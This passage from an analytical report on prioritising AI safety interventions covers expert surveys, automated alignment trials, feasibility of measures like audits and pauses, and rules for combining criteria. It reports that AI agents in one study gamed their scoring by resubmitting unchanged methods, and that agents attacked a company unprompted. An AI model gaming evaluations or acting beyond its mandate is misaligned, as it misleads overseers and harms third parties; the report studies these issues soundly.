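- Importance: "Resolving the core challenges of this sub-area and implementing the resulting solutions" was the condition, and the claim was that it "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
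- Tractability: The condition was "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years". The claim was that it "would lead to significant, measurable advancements", specifically "in addressing this sub-area's underlying challenges".

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25, because they wanted areas that did well on both, and one low rating reduces a product more than a sum. They left out 29 of the 105 areas because these had fewer than three ratings on either statement. The excluded areas included everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They also included auditing mechanisms, so the ranking provides no evidence for or against a candidate like third-party audits (D).

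The five highest scores appear below, along with access control for comparison. The number of people who rated each area is in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
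| 3. Tests of whether models deceive or persuade people, plot in secret, or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4. Tools for supervising what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5. Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 44. Access control and secure interfaces for model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The samples are tiny. If a fourth person had given the top area a 3 for importance, its score would have dropped to 19.13, tying it for fourth place with cyber evaluations. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional. The best-supported area near the top is probably the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities, which came sixth with 16 ratings on each statement and unusually little disagreement.

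The published list of the 15 most promising areas also departs from its own rule, which is to include only areas that average at least 4 on both statements. Two of the 15 fall short on tractability: safety in interactions between multiple agents (3.86) and the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models (3.50). Applying the rule to the full results replaces them with transparency and communication between agents (4.00 and 4.25) and pluralistic value alignment, which means accommodating several value systems at once (4.00 on both). The published list consists of the 15 areas with the highest products of the two scores. Anyone using it to choose grants should decide which of the two rules to use.

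### Did the question favour measurement?

Nine of the 15 areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring. Access control, which would make it harder to steal a dangerous model, ties for third place on importance alone but falls to 44th when the ranking also includes tractability.

The wording may partly explain this. Respondents had to judge whether $10 million would produce "measurable" advancements, and a new evaluation is a visible product that generates numbers, while the only result of better access control may be thefts that don't happen. The form also included a question about which metrics would best show progress in each area, which probably kept respondents thinking about measurement throughout.

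There is also evidence against this explanation. Detecting modified models or poisoned data is measurement work, yet it scored only 3.00 for tractability, while managing conflicts between different values, which is hard to measure, scored 4.00. Several kinds of evaluation also scored very well on importance, even though the statement used to rate importance did not mention measurement.

O'Brien and colleagues blame the budget and the deadline, since access control, supply-chain security and similar areas probably need larger programmes that last for years. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields. Many invitations went to people who had written about the areas under review, and nobody could check for this bias because the survey was anonymous.

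Access control probably scored low mostly because of the budget and the deadline, and partly because of the word "measurable". The survey cannot confirm this because every respondent saw the same wording. A future survey could remove the word for half the respondents and compare the answers. *AI Security Priorities* instead had seven additional experts assess how difficult each area would be to implement. A screening body can similarly rate measurability and likely progress in separate columns, so that readers can tell which of the two is low.

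The importance rating also assumes that researchers have solved the problem and somebody has implemented the solution, while the tractability rating requires only some progress. Ten million dollars might well buy better evaluations of deception, and respondents could correctly agree with the tractability statement on that basis. But those evaluations reduce harm only if a laboratory acts on the findings. Multiplying the ratings therefore credits an area with the benefits of a complete solution when the money may buy only a small part of one.

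### Trying candidates instead of rating them

Some candidates can be tested directly, so nobody has to guess whether they work. The obstacle to testing has usually been labour. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has many more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If AI agents can run the trials, an organisation could test a hundred ideas in the time it takes a panel to discuss them.

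Chen and colleagues tried this on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, in which a model abandons the truth to agree with the user. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write up a method and use it to train a small open model for about thirty minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result. The agent had to finalize its write-up before seeing any score, so it could not invent a justification afterwards.

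All five parts of the criterion were in place. The indicator was a set of three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the baseline was the model's score before training. The comparison was unusually clean, because the researchers still had the untrained model and nothing else had changed. They expressed the size of the change as the share of the available improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline)

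For example, the model Chen and colleagues used to study hallucination (making unsupported claims) started at 0.577 on one benchmark. A method that raised this to 0.79 would close about half the gap to 1. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score 0, even though the ordinary average is 53%. They also excluded any benchmark on which the model already scored above 0.9, because it had little room to improve.

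According to Anthropic, where Kirchner works and Chen was a fellow, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in audits where another AI made up new scenarios, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

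The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates it. Anthropic's headline comparison for deception favors the agents even more. It compares their best methods, which closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, with the average of six human ideas, which was 20%. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

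The human results are more interesting as evidence about expert opinion. Every participant had published on at least one of the ten failures, and a second expert reviewed each submission. Even so, for three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. The geometric mean makes it easy to score zero, but the ideas were plausible, and a panel reading them might well have shortlisted several.

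Testing was also cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, or roughly $6 for each of 150 methods, plus the cost of graphics processors. By comparison, half an hour of an expert's time costs $75 at the $150 an hour that the human researchers received. The estimate for the agents leaves out the labour of building the system and of checking about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand for each benchmark before using it.

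### When a test can replace an opinion

Testing can replace opinion when the failure is common enough to count, a trial is cheap and safe, and someone has held back a test that the candidate's designers cannot see. Training methods that reduce sycophancy meet all these conditions. Of the six invented candidates, the oversight test suite (E) comes closest to meeting them, because a team could build a small version and check whether it distinguishes good supervision from bad. Hired attackers could try to break a prototype of the secure hardware (B). An international agreement on the pace of AI (F) has no small, quick version to test.

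Even a good test covers only what its designers thought to check. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but with a few hundred questions per ability, they could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods passed, although they all made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The study also did not examine whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which would matter a great deal to a laboratory.

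The agents sometimes gamed the scoring. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. A human team under pressure to show progress could do the same, so whoever runs the trials should limit the number of attempts or retest the winner on new questions.

In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. But in this trial the agent was working directly to improve its score in the audits, which had served as the independent test in the main experiments. The result is impressive, though it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

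Rare or new failures may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with no score to improve. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fairly describes where this kind of testing works.

A worse problem arises when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing yet contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and a laboratory would then be confident in an unsafe system. Running more trials would not help, because the same mistaken judgement would affect every score.

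Experts are therefore still needed even for candidates that a body can test, but their role is different. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people then refine the best ones. A screening panel could divide its time the same way. If 40 of its 200 candidates were training methods for well-understood failures, rating them at half an hour each would take 20 expert hours. The panel would do better to spend those hours deciding which benchmarks resemble the harm it is worried about, and let the trials remove the weak methods.

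## Feasibility: possible for whom, by when and at what cost

A training method that makes a model safer in a trial reduces no risk until a laboratory uses it. Feasibility is whether somebody could take that step, and a rating that leaves out the actor, the means or the time is close to meaningless. For example, a laboratory that wanted third-party audits (D in the invented list) could let auditors in within weeks. A government that wanted to force every laboratory to do so would need a law, which might take two years. A charity could do neither, although it could train auditors. Three raters who pictured these three actors might enter 5, 3 and 1 under "feasibility", and all three could be right because each would be rating a different candidate.

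### What can stand in the way

Candidate interventions stall for different reasons that need different remedies, so it helps to rate at least five kinds of feasibility separately. Events in 2026 provide an example of each.

- Technical: does anyone know how to do it? Anthropic (2026) cites a report by RAND on protecting model weights from theft. The report's SL5 standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".
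- Financial: can somebody pay? Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion over five years to such work, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*.
- Legal: does the law allow it? Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that some ways for companies to coordinate a slower pace are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
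- Organizational: are there enough people, and can they be spared? Anthropic says it moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.
- Political: will the people whose consent it needs give it? President Trump said no to a slowdown in September, as Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts.

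A candidate usually has to pass all five, so a high rating on one kind can't make up for a low rating on another. Suppose a panel puts the chance of getting past each obstacle, given that the candidate has got past the earlier ones, at 95%, 90%, 90%, 70% and 30%. The average is 75%, but the chance of getting past all of them is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 16%. A panel that saw only the average would greatly overestimate the candidate's chance of success.

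Feasibility is different from tractability and neglectedness. Nobody could conclude an international agreement on the pace of AI (F) this year, but a small grant for research on how states could check each other's compliance might noticeably improve the agreement's prospects, especially if few people are doing that research.

### An actor who could act but will not try

Political philosophers have tried several definitions of "feasible", each with a problem that a screening panel will recognize. Under one definition, an action is feasible if it is not strictly impossible. Lawford-Smith (2011) points out that almost every proposal in political philosophy would then pass, including those of anarchists and communists. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, give the example of someone with no medical training attempting brain surgery. Success is logically and physically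 possible, but nobody would call it feasible for that person.

Another definition equates feasibility with likelihood. Brennan and Southwood reject this as well, with the example of a father too lazy to go to his daughter's hockey game on Saturday morning. He will almost certainly stay in bed, but nothing prevents him from going, so it would be odd to call his going infeasible. They settle on "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying", a test that the father passes and the untrained surgeon fails.

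In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about, then apply two tests. Under the binary test, an action is infeasible if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of physics. Under the scalar test, an action is more feasible the more likely it is to succeed given soft constraints, such as existing institutions or a shortage of money. Silva (2019) defends this account against its critics in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, and distinguishes what is feasible at one moment from what is feasible over a period, during which people may loosen a soft constraint.

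A laboratory that could admit auditors but refuses to is in the father's position. The following simple formula separates willingness from ability:

chance that it happens = chance that the actor tries × chance of success if the actor tries

| Candidate (invented figures) | Actor tries | Succeeds if it tries | Happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| D. Third-party audits | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B. Tamper-resistant hardware | 90% | 10% | 9% |

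The two candidates are equally likely to happen, but the audits need persuasion or a law, while the hardware needs engineers. A single feasibility score of 9% would hide this difference. Under Brennan and Southwood's definition, the audits score 90%. The laboratory's own board should use that figure, because its own reluctance is no excuse. An outside funder has to treat that reluctance as a fact, so its candidate is "we persuade the laboratory to admit auditors", which it can try and fail to do.

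Brennan and Southwood warn that people who say "we ought to do it" often have some other group in mind. The feasibility test then has to apply to that group. For example, a panel that writes "we should slow AI development" has not yet specified who would slow down.

Critics of the conditional definition, which counts something as feasible if the actor would succeed if it tried, object that it ignores whatever stops the actor from trying. A company may have serious reasons not to pause training, since its rivals may overtake it if it pauses alone, and the world may be no safer. Specifying the outcome as well as the action helps here. Pausing its own training is feasible for the company because it would succeed if it tried, but its attempt to slow the whole industry by pausing might fail however hard it tried.

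How likely success must be to count as "reasonable" is also unsettled. Jumping from a high window is usually unreasonable, but it may be the best option in a burning building. Similarly, a candidate with a one in ten chance of success may deserve a place on the short list if the alternatives are worse. This is a reason to record the chance itself and not just "feasible" or "infeasible".

### A survey in which almost everything was feasible

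*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* dates from November 2024 but is still a good example of experts answering a narrow question about feasibility. The survey began with a literature review. Fifteen people at a California conference rated an early list of 37 measures, which the researchers then refined to 27. Of the 303 experts they approached, 76 completed the questionnaire and another 29 started but did not finish it.

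The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks taken from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. The researchers named eight priority measures, all of which met two tests: more than 40% of the experts had put the measure in their ten, and more than half agreed that it would work against each of the four risks.

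| Priority measure | Agreed it would work (lowest and highest of the four risks) | Called it technically infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | 70–91% | 2% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% | 1% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 1% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63–83% | 3% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% | 2% |
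| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | 1% |
| Risk limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% | 3% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 2% |

By these figures, whistleblower protections and outside assessment of testing also received more than 60% agreement on every risk, although the survey's summary reports this for only the top three measures.

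The last column is nearly useless for choosing between measures, because at most 9% of experts called any one of the 27 infeasible. That figure was for identity checks on customers before they get access to dangerous models. The next highest were 8% for unlearning, which removes specific harmful abilities from a trained model, and 7% for sharing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. At least 91% of experts therefore counted as finding any given measure feasible. A rule that excluded measures more than 10% of experts thought infeasible would not have excluded any.

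The design of the survey made this outcome likely. "Not feasible" meant only that scientific or technical understanding was too immature for a robust version of the measure. Experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. In Brennan and Southwood's terms, they had to assume that everyone was trying. The researchers had also looked for practices that some companies had already adopted, and a practice already in use is technically feasible. Finally, experts could either rate a measure's effectiveness or mark it "not feasible", so an expert with mild doubts about feasibility could not record both those doubts and a rating.

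Written comments were more sceptical, though only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility. Some doubted that anyone could assess a model's risks before training it, when its abilities can only be forecast. Others thought that a model might recover abilities it had supposedly unlearned, or that filtering training data would take a lot of labour and might weaken the model. People from industry, who would know most about the practical difficulties, made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who finished.

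The survey's researchers did not assess cost, and they caution that respondents who agreed that a measure would work were not necessarily endorsing its adoption. The difficulty ratings in *AI Security Priorities* partly fill the gap, as does companies' own experience. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of safeguards that included filters on inputs and outputs. It reports that it could do this alone at reasonable cost to its operations, though this is only one company's account of itself.

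### How political feasibility moved in 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out stricter safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version no longer includes the promise to pause.

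Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so its public case for industry-wide action was weak. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might find the strictest safeguards very hard, or even impossible, to achieve alone. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

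By June, Amodei was calling for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, modeled on aircraft inspections, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that in July, 1,224 employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter about the ability to slow AI progress, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Alberto writes that Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI. In November, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. La Nación reports that the company also adopted a trial rule to wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one.

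Technical progress did little to improve the prospects of embedded evaluators, since Anthropic could have given outsiders desks and passwords in February. By Brennan and Southwood's definition, embedded evaluators were therefore about as feasible in February as in September, but the companies had become more likely to try them. Amodei attributes his change of mind to two developments: AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He also thinks slowing down has become more valuable. He argues that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones, so extra time then would have achieved little.

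In the spring, a screener would probably have rated laboratories' willingness to admit resident evaluators a 2, which would have been far too pessimistic by the autumn. Screeners can also be too optimistic. One who treated the 2023 promise to pause as settled would have been wrong by the end of February.

Commitments therefore deserve partial credit. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the February revision as a broken commitment. In December, he judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluator pledge had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies with trade secrets to protect were not giving evaluators everything an employee can see. A panel could raise its estimate of a company's willingness when the company makes a promise, and again when outsiders confirm that the company has kept it.

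### How often to run the screen again

If ratings can go out of date in seven months, an annual screen is too slow for some candidates. Anthropic's revisions give a rough sense of the pace. The version before 3.0 lasted about nine months. After 3.0, Anthropic issued new versions on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026, although some may have contained only small changes.

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that mature research on AI risk could take decades, so companies should publish imperfect safety commitments early and improve them as they learn. He suggests that critics focus less on the commitments' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether companies list open questions and eventually resolve them. A screening body could likewise publish its doubtful ratings, along with the evidence that would change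 them.

Most of the list does not need a new rating each time. Technical obstacles usually change more slowly than willingness does, and greater willingness will rarely make a candidate with low reach important. If the panel records why it rejected each candidate, it can recheck only those that failed because somebody was unwilling. If that was the only reason for 40 of 190 rejections, rechecking them at ten minutes each would take less than seven hours a quarter, or about 27 hours a year. Repeating the whole first pass on 200 candidates would take 100 hours each time.

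Some events justify an extra review: a serious incident, a new law, a change of government, or a rival's commitment that removes the fear of acting alone. But reviewers can overreact to the news. If a project takes eighteen months, people need to be willing to use the result when it is ready, and their mood this week is weak evidence of that. A draft law or a tested audit procedure can be worth preparing while nobody wants it, because there may be no time to develop one after an incident.

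### Does a feasibility test favour the status quo?

Candidates that powerful organizations dislike will get low feasibility ratings for that reason, so screening tends to keep what those organizations would accept anyway. Low ratings can also be self-fulfilling. If every panel drops the international agreement (F) as hopeless, nobody drafts its terms or works out how to verify compliance, and it remains hopeless partly for that reason.

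The people best placed to judge feasibility may also have an interest in the answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He may be right, but he runs one of the companies that would have to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that it is best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to persuade China that the effort is serious before negotiating an international slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

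Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. The question is useful because "infeasible and undesirable" combines two claims that need different evidence. A panel can similarly ask how much risk any candidate with a low feasibility rating would remove if everyone whose consent it needs agreed to it. The answer is the candidate's reach rating, provided that raters did not lower that rating because the candidate would be difficult to carry out.

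Brennan and Southwood give a philosophical reason for separating the two judgements. They hold that feasibility limits what people ought to do much more than how they ought to think about it. Someone who has carelessly missed the only flight to a friend's wedding can no longer have a duty to be there and ought to call and apologize instead, but it is still true that they ought not to have missed the flight. Similarly, a panel can decline to recommend F this year and still record that F would do more good than anything on the short list.

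One practical reply to the objection is to rate feasibility late, after reach, so that the panel at least sees what it is giving up. This takes only a few minutes for each difficult candidate, but it may make feasibility count for more in the final choice. People in Van Zee and colleagues' experiments discounted whatever they had already screened on. If panels do the same, they will give feasibility more weight when they have only just considered it, and difficult candidates will stay in longer but still be rejected at the end.

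Another reply is to drop candidates only for hard constraints, let soft ones affect the ranking, and keep a separate list of important candidates that are too difficult for now. A funder could start such a list with areas like access control, which experts in the IAPS survey thought important but hard to advance on the funder's budget. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a comparable division between recommendations for the whole industry and what the company plans to do regardless of others.

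Ideas on a separate list can easily be forgotten, so each entry needs an event that would prompt a review and, if possible, a step that somebody could take now. For the international agreement, that step might be research on verification, which could itself be considered for the short list.

The objection does not justify ignoring feasibility, because a panel that gives all ten places to proposals nobody can carry out will reduce no risk. But weakening a candidate until it becomes easy is a bad way to pass the test. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have kept its old policy by defining the higher safety levels so that compliance was simple, and says that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Panels face the same temptation when they reword a proposal. If they turn F from a binding limit on the pace of AI into an annual meeting about that pace, its feasibility might rise from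 1 to 4, but they would also have to re-rate its reach.

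## Combining the criteria: thresholds, weights and ratios

A panel that has rated every candidate for reach, measurability and feasibility still needs a rule for combining the three ratings into a decision. The rules differ mainly in whether a high rating on one criterion can make up for a low rating on another. Secure hardware (B), with a reach of 5 and a feasibility of 2, drops out immediately under one common rule and ranks first of the six candidates under another.

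### Five rules

| Rule | Formula | Can strength offset weakness? | What the scale needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Keep a candidate if every rating is at least the minimum | No | An agreed meaning for the minimum |
| Lexical order | Rank by the first criterion; use the next one only to break ties | No | A clear order from worse to better |
| Weighted sum | (w₁ × reach) + (w₂ × measurability) + (w₃ × feasibility) | Yes, at a fixed rate | Equal steps between ratings |
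| Product | reach × measurability × feasibility | Yes, but a rating near zero ruins the total | A true zero |
| Ratio | benefit ÷ cost | Yes, if benefit grows in proportion to cost | A true zero for benefit and cost |

A threshold of 3 on each criterion keeps incident reporting (A), audits (D) and the agent test suite (E). The result depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 2 would keep everything except the international agreement (F), while a threshold of 4 would keep nothing, because A, D and E each score 3 on at least one criterion. The advantage of the rule is that raters only have to agree on which interventions meet the threshold, not on how much better a 5 is than a 4. The drawback is that B, which misses by one point on one criterion, is rejected along with F, which falls short on two.

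Thresholds make most sense for criteria that an intervention must meet to have any value. If nobody could build the hardware, for example, its reach would be irrelevant. A minimum for reach is harder to justify, because even the resource hub (C) might be worthwhile if it cost very little.

Lexical order ranks candidates by the first criterion and uses each later one only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. Ranking by reach, then measurability, then feasibility gives B, F, A, D, E, C, so the agreement (F) comes second despite having the lowest possible rating for feasibility. A finer scale makes this worse because it produces fewer ties. If the panel replaced its ratings for reach with the shares of risk in the earlier example, from 8% for F down to 1% for C, no two candidates would tie and the other two criteria would never affect the ranking.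 Few panels believe that a slight gain in reach outweighs any loss of feasibility, so lexical order is more useful for breaking ties left by another rule.

With equal weights, the weighted sum puts E first with 12 points. Tripling the weight on reach puts B first with 20, although the threshold removed it. The lead changes at a weight of 2, where A, B, D and E all score 15. A panel that triples the weight accepts losing three points of feasibility to gain one point of reach, wherever on the scale those points lie. That might be acceptable when feasibility falls from 5 to 2, but a fall from 4 to 1 makes a likely success nearly hopeless.

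The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, gives a test for this problem. Scores can be added only if people can trade any two criteria against each other without asking how the option scores on a third. If someone answers "it depends", the guide says the panel should look into it. The criteria here fail the test, because an extra point of reach is worth very little in a candidate that will almost certainly never happen.

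Multiplying handles this better. If reach is the share of risk a candidate would remove and feasibility is the chance that it happens, their product is the expected reduction in risk. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability in a similar way. Multiplying all three raw ratings also puts E first, with 60, ahead of A and D with 48 each. But 1-to-5 ratings are a poor substitute for the real quantities. F's feasibility rating of 1 is a fifth of C's rating of 5, but their actual chances might be 5% and 90%. Measurability doesn't belong in the product because it doesn't change how much risk a candidate removes, but it could serve as a threshold or tie-breaker.

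The ratio rule needs costs, so suppose the six interventions cost the amounts below. The last column is the share of total risk each would remove if it worked, divided by its cost.

| Candidate | Minimum of 3 | Plain sum | Sum with reach × 3 | Product | Cost, $ million | Percentage points of risk per $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Incident reporting | Kept | 11 | 19 | 48 | 5 | 1.0 |
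| B. Secure hardware | Dropped | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.14 |
| C. Resource hub | Dropped | 10 | 14 | 30 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| D. Third-party audits | Kept | 11 | 19 | 48 | 10 | 0.6 |
| E. Agent test suite | Kept | 12 | 18 | 60 | 2 | 1.5 |
| F. International agreement | Dropped | 8 | 18 | 10 | 20 | 0.4 |

The resource hub, which failed the threshold, now ranks first. Ranking by ratio gives the same order as ranking from cheapest to most expensive. Costs differ by a factor of 100 and benefits only by a factor of eight, so cost almost entirely determines the order. The Government Analysis Function warns that this sort of mismatch makes it impossible to compare very cheap and very expensive options properly, and suggests comparing options within bands of similar cost.

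The guide also says that ratios are wrong for choosing a single option but acceptable for spreading a budget over several, provided that zero on the benefit scale means no value. A funder with $20 million could work down the last column from the top and fund C, E, A and D. A ministry with time for only one measure would do better with audits than with C, because audits would remove 6% of the risk and C would remove 1%.

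HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, is wary of benefit-cost ratios even for public spending, where economists can often express benefits in pounds. Its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects arbitrary minimum ratios and notes that the Treasury does not simply rank projects with different objectives by their ratios.

### How a panel should set weights

A criterion's weight should reflect how much the options differ on it, not just how important it is in general. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), another British guide, illustrates this with the choice of a family car. Nearly everyone would give safety a large weight, but if all the cars under consideration are about equally safe, safety can't help anyone choose, and a large weight only magnifies trivial differences.

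The guide recommends swing weights. The panel decides which criterion has the most important gap between its worst and best options, and gives that criterion a weight of 100. It then weights the other criteria by comparing their gaps with that one. For the six candidates, the panel would compare an improvement in reach from 2 to 5 with an improvement in feasibility from 1 to 5. If feasibility had the weight of 100 and the improvement in reach mattered half as much, reach would get 50.

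The right weights depend on which interventions are being compared. If the panel first applied the threshold of 3, only A, D and E would remain, and their feasibility ratings run from 3 to 4. Going from 3 to 4 matters far less than going from 1 to 5, so feasibility should get a smaller weight. If the panel rescales each criterion to fit the finalists but keeps the weights it set for the long list, it will exaggerate small differences.

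Tofallis shows in *Add or Multiply?* that rankings by weighted sum can change markedly with the method used to make different columns comparable. Suppose the panel scores the worst candidate in each column 0 and the best 100, then adds the columns. A and D tied on the plain sum, but A now leads by 183 to 175, because feasibility has the widest range of ratings and each feasibility point now adds less to the total. B leads C by 158 to 133. If F then leaves the list, B and C tie at 100, although neither has changed. Fixing the top and bottom of each scale before rating any candidates prevents this shift.

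Products avoid part of the problem, since multiplying a whole column by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking still depends on where the scale starts. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 multiply to 25, and ratings of 3, 3 and 2 multiply to 18. If the panel renumbers its 1-to-5 scale as 0 to 4, the products become 0 and 4, and the order reverses.

### Threshold first, then weights

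Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for judging spending proposals, officials first list the critical success factors, which are the attributes an option must have, such as being affordable and achievable. An option that lacks one does not reach the shortlist, however good it is otherwise. Officials can then use swing weights to settle complicated trade-offs among the remaining options, and the final shortlist should have around five. The manual recommends against simple "weighting and scoring", such as the plain sum above, because it lacks an objective basis.

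This sequence would drop B, C and F from the six. Tripling the weight on reach would then leave A and D tied for first among the remaining three, with 19 each. The result depends less on the weights than on whether B should be dropped, which is justified only if its rating of 2 reflects a hard constraint.

Outranking is a compromise between thresholds and sums. In *Multi-criteria analysis*, an older British manual, one option outranks another if it does better on enough important criteria and is not much worse on any. Suppose "much worse" means two points or more. The test suite (E) beats incident reporting (A) on measurability and feasibility and is only one point behind on reach, so it outranks A. It beats the hardware (B) on the same two criteria but is two points behind on reach, so it does not outrank B. In the manual's terms, E and B would be "incomparable".

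That answer accurately describes a choice between a modest project that would probably succeed and an ambitious one that probably wouldn't, whereas total scores of 12 and 10 would make the choice look settled. Many panels would still find the answer unsatisfying, and the manual itself describes the definitions as rather arbitrary.

### A ranking of 68 security projects

The most detailed recent use of these rules in AI safety is *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026 by researchers at the security company Irregular, RAND and several other institutions. They wanted to find the most valuable ways to protect AI systems from theft and sabotage, and to protect everyone else from attacks that use AI.

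Irregular and RAND invited 30 experts to interviews and conducted five interviews, which produced a list of 60 projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates, leaving 68 to score. Participants rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their reasons in small groups. They could skip projects.

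Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, rated the effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched five years of publications, company blogs and software repositories for existing efforts on each project. They excluded student work, hackathon demonstrations and anything else too small to make substantial progress. The formula for cost-effectiveness combined all three results:

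cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last part represents neglectedness. A newcomer gets full credit for a project if nobody else is working on it, and a tenth of the credit if nine teams already are. This is a sensible default when nobody knows how good the other teams are, but it gives the newcomer an average share of the credit, whereas a funder wants to know what one more team would add. A tenth team might add almost nothing to a problem that the other nine are about to solve, or a great deal to one where all nine are stuck.

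Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted them:

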